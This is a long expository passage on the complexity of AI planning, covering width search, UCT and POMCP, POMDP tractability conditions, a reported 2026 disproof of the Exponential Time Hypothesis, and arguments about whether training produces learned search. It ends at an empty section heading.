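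Bäckström and colleagues proved that finding a plan of at most *k* actions is complete for the class W[2]. W[2] contains W[1], which contains FPT, the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. Theorists believe that the three classes are different. If so, short plans alone do not make planning fixed-parameter tractable.

For example, a firm with 1,000 possible depot sites may want to choose ten that together serve every neighborhood in a city. As a planning problem, this has one action per site, and each action makes "served" true for every neighborhood its site can reach. The actions have no preconditions and delete nothing. A plan needs only ten steps, but there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten sites, and checking them all at a million per second would take more than eight billion years.

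Putting a fixed limit on the number of effects per action helps only a little. The problem is usually W[1]-complete under such a limit, even when every action has one precondition and one effect. It becomes fixed-parameter tractable when actions have no preconditions and at most two effects, but few practical problems are that simple.

Plan length is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The dispatcher's plan can take forty actions, but each delivery has a width of at most 2. In the depot problem, each goal has a width of 1, and SIW can easily find some set of sites by adding one useful site at a time, but finding a set of no more than ten is hard.

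The belief that FPT and W[1] differ has less support than it used to. Bottesch (2017), in *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability*, gave two reasons for it. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the classes differ but has since been disproved. The other was that nobody knows how to replace lucky guesses with an efficient calculation, which is also the usual reason for believing that P and NP differ. However, FPT ≠ W[1] is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, so proving P ≠ NP would not settle it.

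Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that the disproof leaves open whether W[1] is larger than FPT. A version of the hypothesis is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], where M[1] is a class contained in W[1]. The new algorithms refute that version, so FPT and M[1] are the same. Bottesch had taken similarities between M[1] and W[1] as a sign that FPT ≠ W[1] was nearly as strong an assumption as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Those similarities are now some reason to doubt that FPT ≠ W[1].

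The W[2] result for planning in general needs only the weaker assumption that FPT ≠ W[2], which could be true even if FPT and W[1] were equal. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, Peter Jonsson, who worked on both the causal-graph and short-plan results, believes the disproof could affect much of his research. But the disproof hasn't produced a fast algorithm for finding short plans.

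### Structure in the benchmarks

People wrote the domains in the width experiments, and a competition is not very informative if no planner can solve its problems. The low widths may therefore partly reflect how people write benchmarks.

A problem's width can depend on which facts are used to describe it. In the blocks world, the single fact "nothing on A" summarizes the positions of all the other blocks relative to A. Without it, a width search might have to track those blocks separately. Whoever writes the problem also decides how the goal is divided. Suppose the delivery problem had one goal, "job finished", and a final action that made it true once all ten packages were in place. SIW would then have a single goal of large width and nothing to split. A planner that uses landmarks could recover the division, since every package must be at its destination before the final action.

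But few of these domains can have been designed for low width, because most are older than this definition of it. Some also came from practical problems. In a domain about restoring power after a fault in an electricity network, 92% of single goals had a width of 1. In two domains about moving oil products through pipelines, nearly all had a width of 1 or 2. However, researchers simplified these problems for competitions, which may have removed some of the difficulty.

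Bonet and Geffner, in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, wrote that there was no good explanation for why so many benchmark domains have low width. They related low width to the existence of general policies, which are rules that choose the best action in every problem of a domain and need to track only a few facts at once. Width search may therefore often suit the same domains where a good domain heuristic exists. A stored rule would be faster there, but width search does not need anyone to discover the rule first.

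Video games test planners on problems that were not designed for them. In 2015, Lipovetzky, Miquel Ramírez and Geffner applied width search to Atari games, treating each of the console's 128 bytes of memory as a variable with 256 possible values. With *k* = 1, each search could keep at most 32,768 states, and it did well against the tree-search method then used for these games. The planner worked without a list of facts chosen to make the games easy, but it had an exact simulator that it could return to any earlier state, which an agent acting in the real world does not have.

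## Approximate planning when the state is hidden

The Atari planner relied on a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns what might happen next. A simulator is often much easier to write than the table of transition probabilities that defines an MDP. For example, a few lines of code can shuffle a deck of cards, but nobody could list all 8 × 10^67 orders. Planners for large problems with chance outcomes or hidden states therefore often run a simulator many times and choose an action that is probably close to the best.

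### Sparse sampling and UCT

In 1999 Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published a planner of this kind, called sparse sampling, for agents that see the current state. The planner simulates each action *C* times from the current state, then *C* times from each resulting state, and so on until it is *H* steps ahead. It then works backward from the final states, which it values at zero. The estimated value of an action is its immediate reward plus *γ* times the average value of the *C* states that followed it, and the value of a state is that of its best action. The agent takes the first action with the highest estimated value, sees the resulting state, and plans again from there.

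The amount of computation needed does not depend on the number of states, because the accuracy of an average depends on how many samples go into it and how much they vary. For the same reason, a pollster needs no larger sample for a large country than for a small one.

Looking further ahead, however, takes far more computation. With 4 actions and 10 samples of each, every step multiplies the number of leaves in the tree by 40. Five steps give 40^5, or about 10^8, leaves. Ten steps give about 10^16, which would take more than 300 years to process at a million per second. If the planner looked 200 steps ahead, as a discount factor of 0.95 can require, the number of leaves would have 321 digits.

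Kearns, Mansour and Ng proved that no planner can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case if it learns about the world only by running a simulator. Suppose there are two actions at each of 30 steps, and only one of the 1.1 billion possible sequences earns a reward. The planner would have to try about half of them on average. A planner with a STRIPS description might do much better, because it can read what the reward requires from the operators.

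A designer who already has a set of candidate policies can use a simulator to choose among them. In a companion paper, Kearns, Mansour and Ng showed that this works even when the state is hidden. The amount of simulated experience needed still grows exponentially with the horizon, but only logarithmically with the number of candidates, so choosing among a million policies takes about twice as much as choosing among a thousand. The designer must still evaluate each one.

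Sparse sampling spends as much time on bad actions as on good ones. UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006, runs one simulation at a time and uses the earlier results to decide where to look next. For each state in its tree, it records the number of visits *N*, the number of times *n* it has tried each action there, and the average total reward that followed. It then picks the action with the highest value of

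average + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where the constant *c* controls how much it explores. Suppose that in 100 simulations a planner has tried a main road 80 times, with an average reward of 0.60, and a back road 20 times, with an average of 0.50. If *c* is 1, the main road scores 0.84 and the back road 0.98, so the planner tries the back road next. Each further try shrinks the back road's bonus, and if its results stay poor, the planner soon returns to the main road.

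The tree grows deep along promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere, so UCT can look much further ahead than sparse sampling in the same time. As the number of simulations increases, the probability that UCT recommends a wrong action goes to zero. Within a few years, programs based on UCT played Go much better than earlier programs had. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a related search with neural networks.

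UCT can also be extremely slow when the best plan looks bad at first. In 2007 Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos constructed a tree in which every step toward the best outcome looks slightly worse than stopping. UCT takes far longer to find that outcome than it would take to try every path, because its running time is a tower of exponentials almost as high as the tree is deep.

### POMCP

Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, adapted UCT to hidden states. Their planner, POMCP, keeps a tree of histories instead of states, because the agent knows what it has done and observed but not where it is. It represents its belief as a collection of possible states, in which likelier states appear more often. In the game of Battleship, where the hidden state is the opponent's layout of ships, each simulation goes as follows:

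1. POMCP picks a layout at random from the collection and pretends that it is the true one.
2. It chooses a shot with UCT's formula, and the simulator returns a hit or a miss. POMCP moves to the matching branch of the tree and repeats this step.
3. When it reaches a history that is not in the tree, it adds that history and finishes the game with a simple rule, such as shooting at random.
4. It updates the averages for every history it passed through.

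After a second or so, the agent takes the shot with the best average. It then follows the branch of the tree that matches the real result, say a miss. It keeps the layouts that reached this branch in the simulations as its new collection and discards the rest. POMCP therefore never has to apply Bayes' rule to every possible layout. But after many moves, few or no layouts may be left. Silver and Veness dealt with this by making small random changes to the remaining layouts and keeping the changed ones that fit the latest observation.

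On a 10 × 10 board, Battleship has about 10^18 states. POMCP sank all the ships in over 50 fewer shots on average than random play, and over 25 fewer than a common human strategy that chooses at random among sensible shots. Silver and Veness also tested it on a version of Pac-Man with about 10^56 states, in which the player gets only ten yes-or-no signals per move, such as whether a ghost is in view to the north. POMCP scored about 260 points, compared with 130 for a planner that ran simulations but built no tree. Adding a few simple rules about which moves to prefer raised POMCP's score to over 300 and the other planner's to 230, so in this game domain heuristics and general search worked better together than either did alone.

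The hardness theorems also apply to POMCP. In the secret-clause game with 40 variables and 160 clauses, each variable appears in 12 clauses on average. Suppose that setting one variable to true satisfies seven of its clauses and setting it to false satisfies the other five. If the agent sets the remaining variables at random, it earns the reward 87.7% of the time with "true" and 87.3% with "false". Detecting that difference reliably takes tens of thousands of simulations. Even then, the setting with the better average may not belong to any assignment that satisfies all 160 clauses.

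### Planning at selected beliefs

POMCP plans while the agent acts. Point-based planners do most of their work beforehand, by finding good actions for a limited set of beliefs.

Planners can use the fact that the value of any fixed plan is a straight-line function of the belief. In the tiger problem, let *b* be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right door earns an average of 10*b* − 100(1 − *b*) = 110*b* − 100. The value of a longer plan, which includes a response to each growl, is also a straight line, and the best achievable value at any belief is the height of the highest line there. There are 3 plans of one step, 27 of two steps, 2,187 of three steps and more than 14 million of four steps. An exact planner can discard any line that is never the highest, but in large problems too many remain.

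In 2003 Joelle Pineau, Geoffrey Gordon and Sebastian Thrun proposed point-based value iteration, which keeps only the best line at each chosen belief. Each iteration finds these lines by looking one step ahead from every chosen belief. With *k* beliefs, the method never keeps more than *k* lines.

In the tiger problem, five beliefs are enough, one for each difference in growls the agent has to remember. With a discount factor of 0.75, the best policy is worth 1.93 when both sides are equally likely, 3.91 when one side is ahead by one growl, and 8.13 when it is ahead by two.

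In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note that the error of point-based value iteration depends on how densely the chosen beliefs cover the possible ones. Another point-based planner, heuristic search value iteration, keeps an upper and a lower bound on the true value and can make the gap between them as small as desired. Both guarantees depend on discounting.

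Silver and Veness compared POMCP with a fast point-based planner, SARSOP, on a problem where a robot explores a grid of rocks. The robot knows its own position but not which rocks are valuable, and its sensor becomes less reliable with distance. SARSOP had about 1,000 seconds to plan in advance, and POMCP had one second per move. The table shows each planner's average discounted reward.

| Problem | States | SARSOP | POMCP |
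|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 12,544 | 21.4 | 20.7 |
| 11 × 11 grid, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 21.6 | 20.0 |
| 15 × 15 grid, 15 rocks | 7,372,800 | no result | 15.3 |

Point-based planners do surprisingly well, given how quickly the number of possible beliefs grows with the number of states. If probabilities come in steps of 0.1, there are 92,378 beliefs over ten states and about 4 × 10^13 over a hundred. David Hsu, Wee Sun Lee and Nan Rong offered an explanation in 2007. An agent that starts from a known belief can reach only some of the others, and many of those are close together. The covering number is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that cover all the reachable beliefs. They proved that a planner can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in this number.

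In the rock problem, the robot always knows its position, so its beliefs differ only about the rocks. The covering number tends to be small when the agent can see most of the variables or when only a few states are possible at a time.

An agent with a good policy may visit far fewer beliefs than it could reach. Given a set of points that covers the beliefs an optimal policy visits, a planner can find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. But without that set the problem is NP-hard, even if a small one exists. SARSOP estimates which beliefs a good policy would visit and concentrates on those. This often works, but no such method can be both fast and always right unless P = NP.

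### Observability

Whether the covering number is small depends on everything that can happen in the world, which is hard to check in advance. Golowich and colleagues looked for a condition on the agent's sensors alone. They pointed out that designers often cannot change how the world behaves but can install more or better sensors.

Their condition, observability, requires different beliefs to predict noticeably different observations. Let *b* and *b′* be any two beliefs, and let *Ob* and *Ob′* be the probabilities they give to each observation. A POMDP is *γ*-observable if

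‖*Ob* − *Ob′*‖ ≥ *γ* ‖*b* − *b′*‖

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. (This *γ* is unrelated to the discount factor.) A perfect sensor has a *γ* of 1, and an agent without observations has a *γ* of 0. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has a *γ* of 1/2, because it shrinks every difference between beliefs by half.

For *γ* to be positive, the sensor must be able to tell apart any two beliefs about the state, not just any two states. Suppose that two packages are each at depot A or depot B, and each report names one package, chosen at random, and gives its location. Each of the four possible states produces a different distribution of reports. But a dispatcher who believes that the packages are together, equally likely at A or at B, expects exactly the same reports as one who believes that they are apart, equally likely either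 way round, so *γ* is 0. Golowich and colleagues proved under the Exponential Time Hypothesis that planning can take exponential time when a POMDP meets only the weaker condition that the sensor can tell any two states apart.

Observability makes planning easier because the effect of old beliefs fades. If two agents in the tiger problem start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 that the tiger is on the left, three growls from the left raise these to 0.995 and 0.999, so either agent could forget its starting belief and lose almost nothing.

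The general argument uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If *b* is the correct belief and *b′* is a mistaken one, then on average each observation changes their divergence as follows:

*D* after = *D* before − *D*(*Ob*, *Ob′*)

In an observable POMDP, *Ob* and *Ob′* differ whenever the beliefs do, so each observation reduces the error on average. The agent's actions cannot increase it again, because both beliefs go through the same transitions, which never increase the divergence. Golowich and colleagues proved that after *t* steps the expected difference between the beliefs is at most (1 − *γ*⁴)^*t* × *S*, where *S* is the number of states.

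A planner can therefore ignore everything except the last few actions and observations. With *A* actions, *O* observations and a horizon of *H* steps, it finds a policy within *ε* of the best in time

*H* × (*OA*)^(*C* log(*SH*/*ε*)/*γ*⁴)

where *C* is a constant. For a fixed *γ*, this is quasipolynomial, since the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

The algorithm is still far too slow to use. With *γ* = 1/2, 1,000 states and an allowed error of 0.01, the bound on fading beliefs gives a memory of 179 steps. An observable POMDP must have at least as many observations as states, so with four actions each step has at least 4,000 possible action-observation pairs. The number of possible 179-step memories therefore has at least 645 digits.

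In practice, beliefs may fade much faster than the bound suggests. If the true state never changes, the sensor that is right half the time will report it twice in four readings on average. The odds in favor of that state are then usually hundreds to one, because two wrong readings seldom agree when there are 1,000 states. The bound is larger because it covers every way the world could change and every sensor with the same *γ*.

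### Decodability

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) proved a similar result from a weaker condition. A POMDP is *ρ*-decodable if some rule guesses the state correctly from the latest observation alone with probability at least *ρ*, whatever the true state is. For the sensor that is right half the time, the rule is to guess the state the sensor reports.

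The two-package problem is decodable even though it isn't observable. After a report that package 1 is at depot A, the dispatcher can toss a coin to guess where package 2 is. This guess is right half the time in each of the four states, so *ρ* is at least 1/2. A sensor can also have fewer readings than there are states. If it reports only a truck's district, and each district has three depots, guessing at random among the three gives a *ρ* of 1/3.

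With a *ρ* of 1/2, the chance that seven guesses in a row are wrong is less than 1%. If the planner had a record of which guess was the last correct one, it could start from that state and compute the current belief from the actions and observations since then. It has no such record, so it keeps a probability for each of the last *L* steps that the last correct guess happened there. Together with the recent history, these *L* numbers adequately summarize the belief. Rounding them to a grid leaves a finite number of summaries, so the planner can work backward from the deadline as in an ordinary MDP.

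The running time is again quasipolynomial for any fixed *ρ*. But a problem with 1,000 states, 1,000 observations and four actions already has about 10^46 possible seven-step histories of actions, observations and guesses. Every POMDP is decodable to some degree, because a blind guess among *S* states is right with probability 1/*S*, but 1/*ρ* appears in the exponent of the time bound. With uninformative sensors, the bound therefore becomes exponential in the number of states.

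Decodability is more practical than observability because a designer can check it. A linear program finds the best guessing rule and its *ρ* in polynomial time, whereas Dobson and colleagues proved that computing the best *γ* is NP-hard in the worst case. Their proof also doesn't rely on old beliefs fading. They described a decodable POMDP in which a mistaken starting belief takes a number of steps proportional to *S* to wear off, too many for a planner that looks only at the last few observations.

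### Posterior-deterministic POMDPs

Both results apply to planning over a fixed number of steps. Without a deadline or discounting, even approximating the best probability of reaching a goal is undecidable. No algorithm can always tell whether that probability is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even when it is guaranteed to be one or the other.

Fijalkow and colleagues identified a class of POMDPs, called posterior-deterministic, for which an algorithm can approximate this probability as closely as desired. In these POMDPs, the current state, the action and the resulting observation together determine the next state. Transitions can still be random, but once an agent knows the state, it will always know it.

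A delivery driver who doesn't know which depot holds a package faces such a problem if the package doesn't move and the driver can see everything else. So does a doctor who can observe a patient's condition exactly but doesn't know which of several types of disease the patient has. The tiger problem also belongs to this class if opening a door ends the game. The corridor problem doesn't, because a robot that tries to move east from square 1 may reach square 2 or stay put, and the two squares look the same.

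In these problems, each state leads to a single next state, so the number of states the agent considers possible never grows. Fijalkow and colleagues used this to study an agent that stays in one part of the world for a long time. Either its observations gradually reveal which of the remaining possibilities is true, or they carry no information about this and the agent can have only finitely many beliefs there. Their algorithm explores a tree of beliefs and handles the two cases separately, so its upper and lower bounds on the probability eventually meet.

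The theorem guarantees an algorithm but not a fast one. The secret-clause game is a posterior-deterministic POMDP, because the clause never changes and the agent sees every variable that chance sets. Planning for this class is therefore still PSPACE-hard.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its disproof

Golowich and colleagues also proved that no planner for observable POMDPs could run much faster than quasipolynomial time, and Dobson and colleagues noted that the same bound covers decodable POMDPs. Both results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which AI models disproved in October 2026.

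Molter defines ETH as the hypothesis that, for some constant *c* > 0, no deterministic algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with *n* variables in time 2^(*cn*), ignoring factors polynomial in the length of the problem. Trying every assignment takes 2^*n* steps. Researchers have reduced this to about 1.31^*n*, or 2^(0.39*n*), with randomized algorithms. ETH implies that such improvements cannot bring the coefficient of *n* in the exponent arbitrarily close to zero.

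According to Infobae, a model at OpenAI found a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) on 16 October and had translated it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, by the next day. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false*. Anthropic announced its own disproof the same day in *A 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT*, which also has a Lean version. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof has a slightly weaker time bound than the paper but still disproves ETH.

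Brunner and colleagues give the running time of both algorithms as

2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)))

The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) goes to zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every positive *c*. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. For a million variables, log log *n* is about 4.3 and √(log *n*) is about 4.5, so the fraction is still close to 1, even before counting the hidden constants.

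Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments instead of looking for one. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* explains how Anthropic's algorithm divides the formula among many tables, each of which shares some bits with every other table. The count is a sum over all the ways to fill in the shared bits. The algorithm rewrites this sum as several simpler sums, some with minus signs, and can compute each one in a convenient order. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the process. Each additional level squares the number of tables and reduces the computation per shared bit by a constant factor. If that factor is 1/√2, the computation per bit falls in proportion to 1/√(log *K*), where *K* is the number of tables, which accounts for the square root in the running time.

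This pays off only for unimaginably large problems. Even after several improvements, Anthropic's algorithm is estimated to overtake earlier methods on general 3-SAT problems only at about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables. The main version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment if there are fewer than about 2^(10^10) variables. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed ETH with Ramamohan Paturi, said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the result would have no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field. Ryan Williams, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, agreed that the result was theoretical but thought it might lead to much more efficient methods in many areas.

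The disproof removes the stated reason to believe that quasipolynomial time is about the best possible for observable and decodable POMDPs, but it doesn't provide a faster planner. The lower bound is proved by translating 3-SAT into planning, so a fast planner would give a fast 3-SAT algorithm, but the reverse doesn't follow.

A slightly weaker bound can probably replace the old one. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(*n*^0.99), or in the time given by replacing 0.99 with any other fixed number below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with it. Brunner and colleagues' examples do not include POMDPs, but their method should extend to them. A typical translation for ruling out times below *N*^(log *N*) would turn a 3-SAT problem with *n* variables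 into a POMDP of size *N* ≈ 2^√*n*. A planner that took *N*^((log *N*)^0.9) steps would then solve 3-SAT in about 2^(*n*^0.95) steps, contradicting the Satisfiability Hypothesis. A polynomial-time planner would contradict it by an even wider margin.

In classical planning, the disproof weakens the time bounds for the NP-hard cases on Bylander's list, but the PSPACE- and EXP-hardness theorems do not depend on ETH.

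A planner can translate a planning problem into a logical formula, as BlackBox did, so a better formula solver could help in principle. But the formula usually has far more variables than the problem has facts. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) shows how easily this cancels the gain. Its example is the requirement that a chosen set of points in a network be connected. The natural encoding needs about *n* log *n* variables for *n* points, which is too many for the paper's algorithms to run in subexponential time in *n*. The expansion is larger for plans, because the formula needs a variable for every fact and operator at each step. A forty-action plan for the ten-package delivery problem takes about 16,500 variables, and even without hidden constants the paper's time bound would be worse than trying all 2^16,500 assignments. Breadth-first search on the original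 problem has only about 2^38 states to visit.

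## When selection favours a planner over stored rules

Evolution and machine learning both produce agents by varying them and keeping the ones that do well. Neither has to produce a planner, even where planning is feasible, because an agent with stored rules may do just as well. Which kind of agent results depends on how much memory and time each needs, and on how easily each can evolve or be learned.

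### A table, a search and a rule

Suppose training has to produce an agent for the ten-package delivery problem, and customers may send each package to any of ten destinations. There are then 10^10 possible goals.

The simplest agent is a table that lists the right action for every state and every goal. With 2.6 × 10^11 states, it has about 2.6 × 10^21 entries. Each entry needs nine bits to specify one of 290 actions, so the table would fill about three billion one-terabyte drives. Looking up an action is fast, but no agent could learn the table from experience. A driver who made one decision a minute, day and night for 50 years, would make about 26 million decisions, or one for every 10^14 entries.

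An agent with a world model and a search algorithm is tiny by comparison. The model fits on a page, and the search algorithm is a few hundred lines of code. But the agent must compute each plan, which takes up to three days with breadth-first search and perhaps a second or two with width-based search.

The dispatcher's rule, which fetches and delivers each package in turn, is even shorter. It picks every action immediately and handles all 10^10 goals, so a large number of goals does not by itself favour a planner.

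Changes to the roads make more difference. The ten locations have 90 one-way roads between them, and each can be open or closed, which gives 2^90, or about 10^27, different networks. A table for all of them would need about 3 × 10^48 entries. The planner only has to update 90 bits in its world model. The rule fails on many of these networks unless someone adds a way to find routes and avoid dead ends, which makes it more like a planner.

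### Rules for a whole domain

Generalized planning is the study of plans that each solve many problems. The problems usually share a domain, so they have the same kinds of actions but different objects, starting states and goals. *Features, Projections, and Representation Change for Generalized Planning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2018) gives the example of uncovering a block *x* in the blocks world. If the gripper is empty, the robot picks up the top block above *x* and puts it on the table. Repeating this uncovers *x* for any number of blocks.

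*Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) states that a policy solves a class of problems exactly when it is closed, safe and acyclic. Roughly, it must always have a next action until it reaches the goal, never enter a dead end, and never return to an earlier state. The dispatcher's rule meets all three conditions if every road runs both ways, but it is not safe if location 7 has no exit.

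A generalized plan can also be a program that reads a problem and writes a plan for it. *GenePlan* (2026) uses language models to evolve such programs and calls them planners. They accept new goals, as a general planner does, but each works in a single domain.

Some domains have no fast policy of this kind unless P = NP. Bäckström and Jonsson constructed one in which every problem has a plan, but even the first action can be hard to choose. Each problem encodes a 3-SAT formula, and the first action commits the agent to proving either that the formula is satisfiable or that it isn't. To prove it satisfiable, the agent sets the variables and points out a true literal in each clause. To prove it unsatisfiable, the agent goes through every assignment and points out a false clause each time, which takes 2.2 trillion actions for 40 variables. Only the correct first action can lead to the goal,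 so the first action chosen by a fast policy for the whole domain would show whether any given 3-SAT formula is satisfiable.

Even when a good policy exists, it may be hard to find. The survey *AI Planning* (2024) notes that generalized plans take little computation to apply, but that even fairly simple languages for writing them can express any computation. No general method can therefore determine whether such a plan will ever finish and reach its goal.

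One way to find a policy is to search during training. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) trained neural networks to score the possible actions in each state. It used these scores to guide a variant of A* on small problems, used the results to improve the scores, and repeated. The trained network can serve as a stored policy that always takes the highest-scoring action, or guide a new search. The table shows the percentage of 90 larger test problems solved each way, with the general planner LAMA for comparison.

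| Domain | Stored policy | Network-guided search | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 100 | 79 | 61 |
| Miconic | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Spanner | 100 | 27 | 33 |
| Ferry | 87 | 77 | 78 |
| Transport | 73 | 57 | 77 |
| Satellite | 61 | 33 | 100 |
| Childsnack | 41 | 29 | 40 |
| Rovers | 24 | 11 | 79 |
| Floortile | 20 | 28 | 13 |
| Sokoban | 14 | 32 | 44 |

The blocks-world policy solved all 90 problems without search, although the largest had many times more blocks than any training problem. But the comparison puts the guided search at a disadvantage, because it could explore at most 10,000 states. The largest Childsnack problem has 46.7 million possible actions in its first state alone. The networks were also better at ranking the actions in one state than at comparing distant states, which a search has to do. LAMA's large lead in Rovers and Satellite comes from a known limit on what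 this type of network can represent, so it doesn't show that those domains lack good policies.

Search did better than the stored policy in Floortile and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where one wrong push can make the goal unreachable. On 1,000 smaller Sokoban puzzles with four boxes, the policy alone solved 681. The same network solved all 1,000 when it guided a search, which explored only 207 states on average.

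### Compactness, variety and unfamiliar situations

Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), asked when training would produce an algorithm that itself searches for solutions. In their account, training can tune an agent's rules in advance, or the agent can search when a problem arrives. A few simple rules give perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so training does not favour an algorithm that searches.

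The first argument for a learned search is that it can be more compact than the rules it replaces. For a maze with a million junctions and three exits at each, a list of the correct exits takes about 200 kilobytes, but a program that can solve any maze takes a few hundred bytes. If training favours short programs, it might produce the general maze solver even when it uses only one maze.

Wentworth gave a reason to expect training to favor compactness. If a policy needs only some of a network's parameters, the rest can take any value, so more of the possible networks carry out that policy and training is more likely to find one. A search that calls itself on subproblems must accept different goals, so compactness should favor a retargetable search over one with a single goal built in.

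The second argument is about variety, and Hubinger and colleagues put it in a simple model. They measured optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose there are *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies *P* bits in total, and it takes *f*(*x*) of them to produce an algorithm that can supply *x* bits by searching. The number of bits each situation receives is then

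(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Training has to divide its remaining effort among all the situations, but the agent can direct its whole search at whichever one arises.

Suppose *P* is 10,000 bits and each bit of search takes 100 bits of training to produce. Putting everything into search then supplies 100 bits per situation, however many situations there are. Tuned rules supply 1,000 bits per situation when there are 10 situations, but only 10 when there are 1,000. Search supplies more than tuned rules once there are more than 100 situations.

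Hubinger and colleagues admitted that *N* is vague, since there are several ways to divide an environment into situations. *N* is effectively 1 in the delivery problem, where one rule covers every goal, so it can't be the number of goals. Variety favours a planner only when no simple rule covers the situations, or when selection can't find one that does.

Thane Ruthenis added a third argument in a comment on Wentworth's post, and Wentworth agreed that it belonged in the post. Agents in the real world often meet new situations, so they cannot have memorized the right response. If a mistake is fatal, they can't learn by trial and error either, so they are under direct pressure to work out a response in advance. This argument applies well to animals that have few offspring and meet many new dangers. But a species can also survive surprises by having thousands of offspring with simple, robust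 responses, as many plants do.

Ruthenis's speculative essay *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* describes how a planner might develop from stored rules. An agent that plays platform games starts with rules such as "jump when a projectile approaches". If the height of its jump varies between levels, it only has to adjust a number. But if any button may also fire a shot, and levels contain traps, enemies and fragile vases, there are too many combinations to memorize. Twenty features that can each be present or absent make about a million combinations. The agent could experiment in each new level, but that might kill it. It does better if it can first try out actions in a world model, and selection then gradually gives more weight to the resulting plans than to the old rules.

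A theorem supports one step in this story. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a world model can be extracted from the policy of any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. The method is to offer the agent two goals and see which one it pursues. For example, a driver might choose between crossing a mountain pass on at most 40 of the next 100 attempts and crossing it on more than 40. A competent driver's choice indicates which is more likely, and repeating the choice with other numbers narrows down the probability of crossing.

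Let *p* be the true probability of an outcome, *n* the number of subgoals the agent can achieve in sequence, and *δ* its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the extracted probability is then at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

If *p* is 0.5, *n* is 101 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error also fell as *n* grew, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

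The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with partial information. An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need a model. Richens and colleagues stress that they proved only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it, so stored rules could encode the same information.

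### Search on a fixed computing budget

Ivan Vendrov challenged the compactness argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. The shortest program for a task can be very slow. For example, a very short program can sort a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order, but this takes about 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles on average for 20 items. People like short programs because they are easy to write, but gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, adjusts the parameters of a network whose designers have already fixed its size and running time.

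Vendrov's example is a network that can perform at most 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training selects whatever performs best within these limits. It does not favour shorter programs, and the computation used for search could have been used for better rules.

A small search could still fit in 100 kilobytes, which can hold about 6,700 states of the delivery problem at one bit per fact. For example, a search for a way to deliver a single package needs to look at most four actions ahead. But a breadth-first search for a complete forty-action plan might have to store billions of states.

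Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expected a penalty on a program's length to favor learned search, and a penalty on its running time to favor rules worked out during training. They also pointed out that training changes a network in small steps, so it might never reach a complete search algorithm if a partial one is no better than none.

*Searching for Search* adds a problem specific to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Information passes through a transformer's layers once, and each layer has its own parameters. An ordinary program can store a routine for evaluating states once and call it repeatedly, but a transformer has to learn a separate copy for each layer that uses it, which makes a learned search much less compact.

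These limits apply to a single pass through the network. Language models now often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and the network makes a new pass for each word. At 50 steps per word, 10,000 words allow 500,000 steps in sequence, all with the same parameters. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected that the ability to save and recall intermediate results would favor learned search.

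Vendrov also allowed some exceptions. Randomly generated mazes, for example, may have too few regularities for any shortcut to beat a search. Evolution is another exception, because it has to store its designs compactly. A human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Even if evolution produced planners for this reason, gradient descent might not, because it sets every parameter directly.

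### What changed Vendrov's mind

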